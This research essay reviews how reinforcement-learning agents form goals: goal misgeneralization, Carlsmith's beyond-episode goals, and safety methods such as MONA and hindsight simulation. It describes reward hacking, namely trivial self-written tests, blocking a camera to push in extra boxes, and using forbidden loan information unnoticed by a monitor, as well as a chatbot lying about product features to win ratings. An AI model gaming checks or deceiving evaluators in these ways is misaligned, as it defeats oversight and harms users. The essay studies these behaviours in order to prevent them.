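These experiments are good evidence that limited agents can serve their designers' goals better by pursuing different ones. They are weaker evidence for stand-in goals that come sooner, because seeking novelty helps an agent search but finding something new isn't itself a step toward getting a worm. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives a closer example, in which a chess program is rewarded for capturing the opponent's queen as well as for winning. Captures come sooner and more often than wins, so they are easier to learn from, but this example is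 an illustration, not an experimental result.

The designers also chose these rewards. An agent would acquire a stand-in by itself only if training favored internal goals in a similar way. If it did, stand-ins should be most useful to agents with moderate foresight and lose their advantage as foresight improves. They could still persist, because a stand-in that leads to the right behavior in training doesn't reduce reward, so training wouldn't select against it.

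### CoinRun and the limits of a temporal explanation

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*: the agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

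Raw scores can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels where it was placed randomly, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it, so it probably scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

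Delay does not explain this result. The agent got its reward the moment it touched the coin, so nothing in the game was closer in time to the reward. If values attached to whatever came just before reward, the agent should have been at least as likely to value the coin as the wall or the direction of travel. Moving right stands out because it was useful throughout every level and didn't require the agent to recognize any particular object.

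Langosco and colleagues also weakened the correlation between the coin and the end of the level without changing the delay before reward. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. It still got its reward on contact, so the improvement must have come from the weaker correlation. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues got a similar result by spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level. Their agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

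The value estimates and the policy went wrong in different ways. The agent's value model gave high estimates near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimates were highest just before the agent reached it, but the policy took the agent straight through every time it got there, in 114 trials. The value model had apparently learned to associate reward with the place where it used to arrive, while the policy had learned to move in a direction that had worked all along. Value estimates can thus center on the moment of reward even when the behavior learned in the same training run does not.

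The Keys and Chests experiment is harder still to reconcile with a simple preference for what comes just before reward. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When this ratio was reversed in the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

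The agent was rewarded when it opened a chest, not when it picked up a key earlier, yet it overvalued keys. TD errors may explain this. Because chests were plentiful, having a key almost guaranteed a reward soon, so once the value estimates were accurate, most of the positive TD error would occur when the agent picked up the key. Opening the chest would bring the reward but use up the key, and the reward and the loss of the key's value would nearly cancel. The key would have become something like a conditioned reinforcer. If this is right, learned values attach to the point at which reward becomes predictable, which may come well before the reward. Langosco and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that keys were a more frequent target than chests and still correlated with reward in training. Both explanations may be true.

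In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so color and shape were equally close to the reward and predicted it equally well. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Its preference for color must therefore come from which feature was easier for the network to learn.

### Separating time, correlation and ease of learning

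Brown and Young studied this last factor much more thoroughly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 298 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colors in small mazes, some on one object and some on two objects in succession. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

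The preferences were orderly. In the agents trained without distracting objects, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem and the line. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Which features are easy to learn evidently depends on the network and the images.

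Values learned in the first stage of training often persisted through the second, even when the second goal didn't share the feature. Earlier values could also block later ones. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises that sum until it reaches a fixed target.

Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a black diamond gives black and diamond a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, red and cross also rise to 2 each. But if the first object was a *red* diamond, the red cross starts with a value of 2. Training needs to add only 2 more, which it divides equally, so red ends at 3 and cross at 1, half the value cross has when the first object is black.

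Delay could therefore affect lasting values indirectly. If an agent first learns to value things close to reward, it may then have less to learn about earlier causes. Brown and Young didn't vary the delay, so their results are evidence only that values learned early can interfere with later ones. The effect may also be small, because a version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as the full model. They trained each agent only once, so some of the differences between agents may be due to chance.

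Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training can leave in place a stand-in goal that correlates with the intended one, if situations that distinguish the two are rare enough. If returns are between 0 and 1 and only 2 percent of training situations distinguish the goals, an agent that always pursues the stand-in loses at most 0.02 on average. A training process that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score might therefore settle on that agent. The theorem doesn't show that this usually happens, and in CoinRun, 2 percent of such situations did a great deal to help agents learn the intended goal.

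They propose training on the situations where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the intended goal then keeps encountering situations where doing so loses reward. In their experiments, methods based on this idea led to less goal misgeneralization than training on a fixed mix of situations, though not in every case.

By the same arithmetic, discounting could make a stand-in harder to remove. Suppose pursuing it makes the agent lose a reward of 1 in every episode, but 194 steps later. With γ at 0.98, that loss counts for only 0.02 at the time of the decision, about the same as an immediate loss of 1 in 2 percent of episodes. A long delay can therefore make two goals about as hard to tell apart as a near-perfect correlation can.

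A fairly simple experiment could distinguish the three explanations. Each training episode would contain one object, either a ring or a cross. Touching it would start a timer, and the reward would come after 2 steps for one object and 50 for the other. All episodes would last equally long, with γ at 1, so that waiting carried no penalty. In the test, both objects would appear at the same distance, and the agent could reach only one. It is important to train on the objects separately because if the agent always passed the ring on its way to the cross, it might later go to the ring first out of habit.

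The researchers would vary the delays, how reliably each object led to the reward, and which object's appearance was easier to learn. They could measure ease of learning beforehand by timing how long agents take to learn to find each object when it is the only goal.

| Main influence on learned value | Object the agent should choose |
|---|---|
| Nearness in time | The one with the shorter delay, if reliability and appearance are matched |
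| Strength of correlation | The more reliable one, even if its reward comes later |
| Ease of learning | The more noticeable one, if delay and reliability are matched |

A second version could test for proxies directly, using the button and lamp with delays from 0 to 100 steps. After training, each agent would choose between pressing a disconnected button and lighting the lamp in some other way. If delay encourages agents to value the button itself, more of them should choose it as the training delay gets longer. The researchers would have to check that every agent had learned the other way of lighting the lamp, since an agent that hadn't would press the button regardless of what it valued.

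Both versions are worth running with one-step value estimates and again with full returns, testing the agents at several points in training. If agents preferred the quicker object only with one-step estimates, and the preference faded as those estimates improved, it would be a temporary stage of learning. If the preference remained after the agents had learned that both objects were worth the same, the early credit would have had a lasting effect on what they pursue.

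## Can training on short episodes produce goals that reach beyond them?

An agent might come to value something that happens before the reward, such as a button press, but it might also come to care about things that happen long after the last reward that affected its training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn to want as many coins as possible within those ten minutes, or over all time.

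### Where the episode ends

Developers usually treat a natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, as an episode and give the reward at its end. Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive episode*. He distinguishes it from the *incentivized episode*, which is the period after an action whose outcomes can affect the gradients, so that training penalizes the model for ignoring them. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update can depend on what happens after July 1, but it may be much shorter. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the incentivized episode.

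The episode that training optimizes over can be longer than the one suggested by how developers score the model. Developers score a language model on each token it predicts, so each token might seem to be a separate episode. But in a transformer, the computation at one token also feeds into the predictions of later ones, and gradients from errors in those predictions flow back to it. Training therefore encourages the model to prepare for later tokens.

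### Why training doesn't reward concern for later outcomes

Suppose that near the end of its ten minutes, the coin collector can either pick up 5 coins or plant a tree that will bear 50 coins an hour later. A model that wants coins over all time plants the tree. It finishes the episode with 5 fewer coins, and the update makes planting less likely. The 50 coins don't affect the update because they don't exist yet. If a choice like this never comes up, the reward favors neither goal, as with the button and the lamp.

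The basic argument against expecting beyond-episode goals is that training can't directly reward concern for what happens after an episode ends, and it penalizes that concern whenever it reduces reward within the episode. Carlsmith points out that the argument applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes. Gradients from month-long episodes depend on a full month of consequences, but they are no more sensitive to the state of distant galaxies in five trillion years than gradients from five-minute episodes are.

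Training on short episodes could produce goals that reach beyond them, even though it doesn't directly reward effects that come after an episode ends. Evolution has had only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about what happens then. But they probably got this concern largely from argument and culture, so evolution is only a loose comparison for a training algorithm.

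### Does a goal need a time limit?

Carlsmith argues that we might still expect beyond-episode goals because goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes for each math problem may learn the goal of solving the problem, without a five-minute limit on that goal. Training would penalize the model if it spent its time writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. But if the model never considers doing this, its goal can remain without a time limit.

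Whether an agent needs extra training to limit its goals to the episode depends on how it makes decisions. Algorithms that learn value estimates usually assign a value of 0 to everything after an episode ends. An agent that chooses actions by these estimates needs no extra training to learn the limit, even if it has no concept of time. An agent that plans toward an outcome using a model of the world may also predict what happens after the episode, and it would have to learn to disregard those later outcomes. Some goals don't concern consequences at all. For example, an agent might aim to give an honest answer regardless of what the answer leads to, and this goal wouldn't extend beyond the episode even though it has no stated time limit.

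A related argument is that unlimited goals are simpler. "Collect stamps" is a shorter instruction than "collect stamps until midnight", so if training favors simple goals, it should favor the unlimited one when both earn the same reward. The simpler goal might earn more if it left more of the network's capacity for collecting stamps. But a goal that is short in English may not be simple for a network to learn, and planning for an unlimited future takes more computation than planning for ten minutes. Carlsmith also doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month", so a preference for simplicity may favor goals with no time limit without favoring long limits over short ones.

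A model may also measure time in its own units. In training, it might learn to finish every task within 100 actions because that is its budget. Those 100 actions would take ten seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second and almost two years for one that acts once a week. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, since a limit on actions needn't match any limit in calendar time. This seems right, but a goal that ends after 100 actions is still much more limited than one that extends indefinitely into the future.

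A model could also develop long-range goals by reflecting on what it wants. Training might first produce a jumble of habits and desires related to coins, like the shards of shard theory, and the model might later decide that it really wants coins over all time. Some people have come to care about the distant future by reflecting this way. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the comparison, because many people never reflect like this, and people who do reflect still often choose short-term goals.

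Developers can try to train out goals that reach beyond the episode. For example, they can offer a model that seeks coins a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalize it for choosing to wait. As with other stand-in goals, whether this works depends on how many training situations would lead a model with such a goal to act differently from one that cares only about the episode. Carlsmith expects this training to be more reliable before the model understands that it is being trained.

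### Training for long-term results on purpose

Developers who want a model to pursue distant results may lengthen its training episodes. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make goals that reach beyond the episode somewhat more likely, mainly because the model gets more practice at predicting and thinking about distant consequences. He describes the rest of his intuition as very hazy.

There may also be a more mechanical reason. Suppose that investments like the coin tree take an hour to pay off. In a five-minute episode, they all pay off too late, so training discourages investing. In a 30-day episode, only investments made in the last of the 720 hours pay off too late. Training would reward investing the rest of the time, and a model that kept investing to the end would lose little reward. The basic argument would still hold, but the penalty it depends on would be much rarer.

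Episodes long enough to include very distant results take too much time. A company can't wait a year after every attempt to measure the profit. It can instead use short episodes and reward actions that seem likely to lead to profit. For example, a programmer might score each feature that a model adds to an app by guessing how many users it will attract. A model that learns to make the same forecast and chooses features accordingly will score well. It could end up with the goal of attracting future users, even though no update depended on how many users the app actually gained.

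The model could instead learn to care about the programmer's opinion. Carlsmith compares the situation to a job where the supervisor is so good at judging long-term promise that employees do best by working for long-term profit without thinking about the supervisor at all. If the supervisor is easier to fool, employees do better by trying to impress the supervisor. MONA, a safety method that also relies on judgments of long-term promise, faces the same uncertainty about which goal the model learns.

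Even if the model learns a long-term goal, it may be the wrong one. A judge might correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to other people. The judge would then treat a model that cares about that harm the same as one that doesn't, although the actual results after three years could reveal the difference.

### Cooperating with a future self

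A model can also act to bring about future outcomes without valuing them. An agent that cares only about how many stamps it collects today will arrange a payment for tomorrow if a dealer offers it stamps now in return. It might also leave stamps for tomorrow's agent because it expects that yesterday's agent, which reasoned the same way, left some for it. Gradient updates based only on today's stamps should discourage leaving stamps, because doing so lowers today's total.

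Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested learners in a game of this kind. At each step, the agent either cooperates with its future self or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and the previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

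Cooperating always lowers the immediate reward by 1/2 and raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step after the first, while one that always defects gets −1/2. Cooperation is the better policy if the discount factor γ is above 1/2, but the researchers set γ to 0, so a learner that responds only to immediate reward should defect.

Agents trained with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, did learn to defect. The agent can't see its previous action, so if it cooperates with probability p, its average immediate reward is p − 1 for cooperating and p − 1/2 for defecting. Defecting earns 1/2 more on average whatever p is, so the average update always favors it.

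Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners or adjusts them. In population-based training, many agents learn in parallel, and at regular intervals the algorithm replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but many cooperated when populations were large and intervals were short. The algorithm compared agents by their reward on the last step of each interval, which was higher for agents that had cooperated on the step before.

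Surprisingly, this happened even when the algorithm made its selection after every step. To explain it, Krueger and colleagues give the example of five cooperators, each getting a reward of 0. If one starts to defect, it gets 1/2, and the algorithm copies it over another agent. On the next step, the original defector gets −1/2 because it defected on the previous step, while the copy gets 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated. The algorithm therefore replaces the original with the copy, and defection doesn't spread further. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so its current reward partly reflects its earlier choices.

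To separate these two effects, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE process that adjusted the agents to increase their total reward over an interval. This also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

Without any outer loop, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and in longer runs this lasted for 50,000 steps. Except for occasional random choices, the agent took the action with the highest estimated value, so it usually repeated its last action. When it cooperated, it had usually just cooperated and got 0, and when it defected, it had usually just defected and got −1/2. Its estimate for cooperating therefore included the future benefit of cooperating. This happened only with an artificial starting point, in which the agent had a memory of defecting twice in a row for a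 reward of −1/2 and began in the state that follows cooperation. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect.

They tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners among several copies of the environment so that when one learner cooperates, a different one benefits. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases with only ten learners and selection at every step. With context swapping, there was also no run in which Q-learning cooperated most of the time.

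In a simulated news service, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users stayed if they liked what they saw. The system's only task was to predict what users would click. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this simulation because the copies of the environment become different over time, so the best behavior in one may not be best in another.

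These experiments are good evidence that an algorithm can respond to later rewards when its designers think it can't. They are weaker evidence for beyond-episode goals in Carlsmith's sense. The policy-gradient agents had only one adjustable number, which set their chance of defecting, so they could hardly have had goals. The outer loops also selected for the later rewards, so those rewards fell within the incentivized episode, even if the designers thought the episode was a single step.

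Outer loops are common. Developers who run several versions of a training process and keep the best one are using an informal outer loop, which could favor models that sacrifice early performance for later gains. But this selection is weak, because choosing one of 20 runs provides at most about 4.3 bits of information, while each run may involve thousands of gradient updates. Carlsmith also expects outer loops to exert much less pressure than gradient descent in many cases.

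### How patient are language models?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured language models' time preferences by having them choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers fitted a curve to a model's choices to find the *indifference point*, the delayed sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If a model's indifference point for a two-year delay were $2,000, it would give money two years away half as much weight as money now.

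The weight GPT-4o gave to delayed rewards closely followed a hyperbolic curve, while an exponential curve fitted poorly. The hyperbolic curve also fitted more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But a hyperbolic curve can still give distant rewards very little weight. For example, a weight of 1/(1 + t), with t in months, leaves money five years away with less than 2 percent of its value. The researchers also excluded models with inconsistent choices from the main analysis.

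Money isn't an ideal test of concern for the future. At 5 percent interest, $1,000 grows to about $1,276 in five years, so even a perfectly patient person should choose $1,000 now over $1,200 in five years. A model's answers to such questions may therefore reflect knowledge of finance more than concern for distant events.

Studies also disagree about how patient the models are. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 valued a dollar a year away at about 31 to 37 cents, depending partly on the language of the question. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted money more steeply than people do. By contrast, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that models were much more patient than people on a standard 27-question test. The models' answers implied that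 a delayed reward lost half its value after 400 to 625 days, compared with about 77 days for people.

Newer models may simply be more patient. When *EconEvals* (2025) had models choose between money now and later on behalf of a user, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more patient and more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the studies used different questions, and small changes can matter a great deal. In a follow-up test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the later reward until the model changed its answer or the reward reached 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, changed its answer on only 8 of the 27 questions. When the even smaller Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 today. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that most models, including several that reason before answering, made choices that didn't fit normal discounting.

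The strongest models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested were much better at respecting deadlines. In one set of questions, the model could choose $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline between one and five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a few others chose the smaller sum at least 95 percent of the time. A small Qwen3 model chose it only about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option came first. Capable models can evidently apply a time limit given in a prompt, so such limits aren't hard for them to represent. This doesn't show whether the goals they learned in training also have time limits.

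### Do these preferences affect what models do?

A preference hardly counts as a goal if it appears only in answers to questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences also motivate them. They confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences among outcomes such as policies and lives saved. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared the texts.

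Texts the models wrote when the prize was an outcome they strongly preferred won 51.2 percent of comparisons with texts they wrote for a much less preferred outcome, which is no better than chance. The models could write better, since texts written after direct encouragement to make an effort won 76.8 percent of the time. They also wrote worse texts when the prize would fund something harmful. The outcomes didn't involve delays, but the result is a good reason not to treat a discount curve as a goal.

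Other evidence is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that in open-ended questions, the largest models named their most valued option more than 60 percent of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models also choose more consistently between real tasks. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single set of values could reproduce models' numerical estimates of a person's preferences, such as how much that person would pay for an item. This bears only indirectly on a model's own goals, because a model might have stable preferences while being inconsistent about someone else's.

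### Concern for the future learned from text

If a language model cares about the distant future, that concern may have come from human text rather than from reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to predict writing by people who save for retirement, plan companies and worry about the climate in 2100. Predicting it well requires some representation of what these people care about, so the model learns to represent long-range goals even though each update depends only on how well it predicted the words. If a user asks how a certain entrepreneur would run a company, the model can reproduce that person's ambitions for the next 20 years.

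Some models' patience changes with the role they are given, which fits this explanation. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested 12 models under different instructions. Two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, became more patient when told to think of the future or act as a finance minister, and less patient when told to imagine a disaster. They also chose patiently when told to answer as an AI. The other models mostly failed to adjust, with some always giving the same answer and others answering almost at random.

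Rios-Sialer and colleagues told two Qwen3 models to answer as people addicted to heroin. On the standard questionnaire, the models' discount rates rose by about 60 percent, whereas real patients' rates are roughly double those of other people. But when the larger model wrote out its reasoning, it chose the later reward on 22 of 27 questions, and its reasoning mentioned staying focused on recovery. It may have been drawing on what people write about recovery rather than on how patients choose.

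Models also seem to represent time preference in a way that applies across topics. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rios-Sialer et al., 2026) reports that adding a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4-fold. A pattern learned from general short- and long-term answers also carried over to advice about money. The model could therefore already have a representation of long-range concern for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

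Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values become more alike as the models become more capable, and suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. This is plausible, but companies also use similar methods after pretraining, which could have the same effect. Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the two explanations.

Pretraining affects how strong Carlsmith's basic argument is, because a model may already have a long-range goal when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning would then only have to leave the goal in place, and would weaken it only where pursuing it reduced reward. For example, a coding agent rewarded only for passing tests could spend so many steps making its code easy to maintain that it failed some of them. Math problems present few such conflicts, so a concern for the distant future could survive a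 lot of training on them.

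## How can training lengthen or shorten an agent's foresight?

A language model may pick up some concern for the distant future from text, but its developers also choose how much of the future its training takes into account. A distant consequence can affect an update in two ways. Developers can wait for it to happen and pass the resulting reward back to the decision, using discount factors, eligibility traces and episode length to control how this works. Or someone can judge the likely consequences when the agent makes the decision, and reward the decision immediately.

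When an agent is rewarded for actual later outcomes, a plan that works gets credit even if every reviewer thought it hopeless. But the credit is late and noisy, and it goes to anything that raised the reward, including actions nobody would have approved. A reviewer can judge a plan immediately, however distant its consequences, but the judgment can reflect only what the reviewer foresees.

Developers already have a practical reason to use judgments of individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, describes how a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer, which has made step-by-step feedback a central problem for the field. Some safety researchers prefer these judgments because they limit what an agent can learn to plan.

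### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone, to get a high reward for something its designers don't want. For example, an early step might weaken the check that a later step has to pass. People may not recognize such a plan even while they watch the agent carry it out.

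Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a message or a block of code.
2. An overseer, which can be a person, another model or a fixed rule, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. This estimate is the *approval*.
3. The algorithm adds the approval to any reward the step earned immediately. The sum is the step's entire return.
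4. The agent takes its next step, which the algorithm treats as a new episode. No later reward or approval flows back to the earlier step.

This amounts to setting γ to 0 and letting the overseer supply the foresight. The agent can still act far-sightedly. If the approval equals the value of the next situation under the best policy, choosing the step with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval produces the best policy. If the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation, because at each step it can choose something better than the expert would. The method can therefore outperform the people whose judgment it uses, as long as they can recognize good steps.

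Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, under its training objective, the agent gains nothing from influencing states or rewards after the current step. It still gains from influencing the approval itself, so it has an incentive to make a step look better than it is.

### Writing easy tests

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted toward the tests.

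The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the model's code passes 70 percent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Leaving aside small penalties for things like long code, the step of writing the tests then has these returns:

| Training | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
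| Ordinary | 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 | 0.09 + 1.00 = 1.09 |
| MONA | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favors trivial tests, and the model trained this way learned to write them. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's code sorted the list. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than the MONA model on the training reward but worse on a separate set of good tests.

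This is good evidence that passing reward back from the second step caused the exploit, since nothing else differed. It is weaker evidence that MONA teaches a model to write good tests. The approval didn't reward coverage, so thorough and trivial tests score the same under MONA in the calculation, and the model may have kept writing varied tests because it already tended to. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, which they think affected what it explored.

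In another experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training led a model to base its decisions on information it was supposed to ignore, and its monitor did not notice. Training with MONA did not have this effect.

### A longer horizon makes cheating likelier

Camera Dropbox is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want the agent to push in one box, after which the camera ends the episode. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole, for a total reward of 2 minus the step penalties.

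Farquhar and colleagues set the approval equal to the value of each situation for an agent that behaves as intended. Blocking the camera is a detour for that agent, so it lowers the approval by a few hundredths. A learner that optimizes one step at a time therefore has no incentive to block the camera, but one whose horizon includes the second box accepts that small loss to gain 1.

Agents cheated more often as the horizon grew from 1 step to the full 50. In a modified version, where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were still safe. How far ahead an agent can safely optimize therefore depends on the length of the shortest exploit, which designers usually don't know.

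When the approval was noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, which brought them closer to the horizons at which cheating earns more reward. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizons still gave good performance without cheating. Agents given no approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but short-sighted agents cheated less with no approval than with very noisy approval.

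MONA can also remove an exploit that an agent has already learned. When training started from a policy that always cheated, MONA replaced the cheating with the intended behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn that behavior from scratch. The intended behavior earned more approval than cheating in this task, unlike in the test-writing task, so the updates could move the policy toward it.

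### What approval can't fix

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on what actually happens next. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried a version in which a frozen model finished each attempt, and they used the quality of the frozen model's decision as the approval. Although they still optimized only one step, the trained model learned to write its first step so that it led the frozen model to the forbidden information, and the exploit returned.

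An overseer's approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. The most cautious overseer asks whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. A slightly less cautious one asks whether it will help the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. Using a prediction market makes approval depend on outcomes again, because traders who notice an exploit will correctly forecast a high reward. At the other extreme, the overseer runs the whole episode and adds up the rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

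MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step. In the test-writing task, the model could write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. A penalty for long code discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. But with smaller steps, the agent optimizes over less of the task, so more of the planning depends on the overseer's judgment.

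MONA also keeps agents from learning good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An expert asked to approve the move would probably have scored it low. Giving up such moves would have no benefit in Go, since the rules define winning exactly. It makes sense when developers distrust their measure of success, but in 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against it for the systems of the time, whose exploits people could still usually find and fix.

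Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with a less ideal overseer. In the original experiment's published data, agents given ordinary training cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict cheating, then used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes.

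That agent trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. An agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The classifiers also needed examples that someone had labeled as cheating, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can recognize the cheating.

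### Showing the judge what happened

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and lets evaluators see consequences before they judge. In ordinary training on human ratings, a shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation hasn't used the product yet. The rating therefore depends on how well the shopper expects the product to work, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. If the chatbot falsely says a television has 8K resolution, the shopper leaves happy and gives the chatbot a high rating.

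Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation adds a step between the conversation and the rating. The simulated shopper decides what to buy, a language model simulates the result of the purchase, and the evaluator rates the chatbot after seeing that result. The simulation of the result doesn't use the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the product sound better than it is. Errors in the simulation still make ratings less accurate.

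The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, with 10,000 training examples for each. The chatbot could see a table of each option's features, but the user had to ask the chatbot about them. A larger language model played the user, simulated the results and gave the feedback. In the shopping setting, training on immediate feedback raised user satisfaction, but the actual benefit to users fell below zero. Training on hindsight feedback, given after the simulated results, raised both satisfaction and benefit.

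They then tested two shopping chatbots, one trained each way, on 200 people. Participants had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about three products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, gave a second rating and chose whether to keep the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
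| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so you could not have used them to tell which chatbot was misleading people. The differences in the other rows are large, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance. The effect also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On a separate hallucination test, the untrained model averaged 0.44, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.43, and the one trained with hindsight 0.50.

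### Foresight against hindsight

MONA prevents exploits that build up over several steps, but it is weak against a single misleading answer that earns a good rating. Hindsight prevents such answers from earning good ratings but is weak against multi-step exploits. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback shows what can happen under MONA when a step fools the overseer. Its ratings came before the purchase, so like the overseer's approval, they were judgments that didn't depend on real outcomes.

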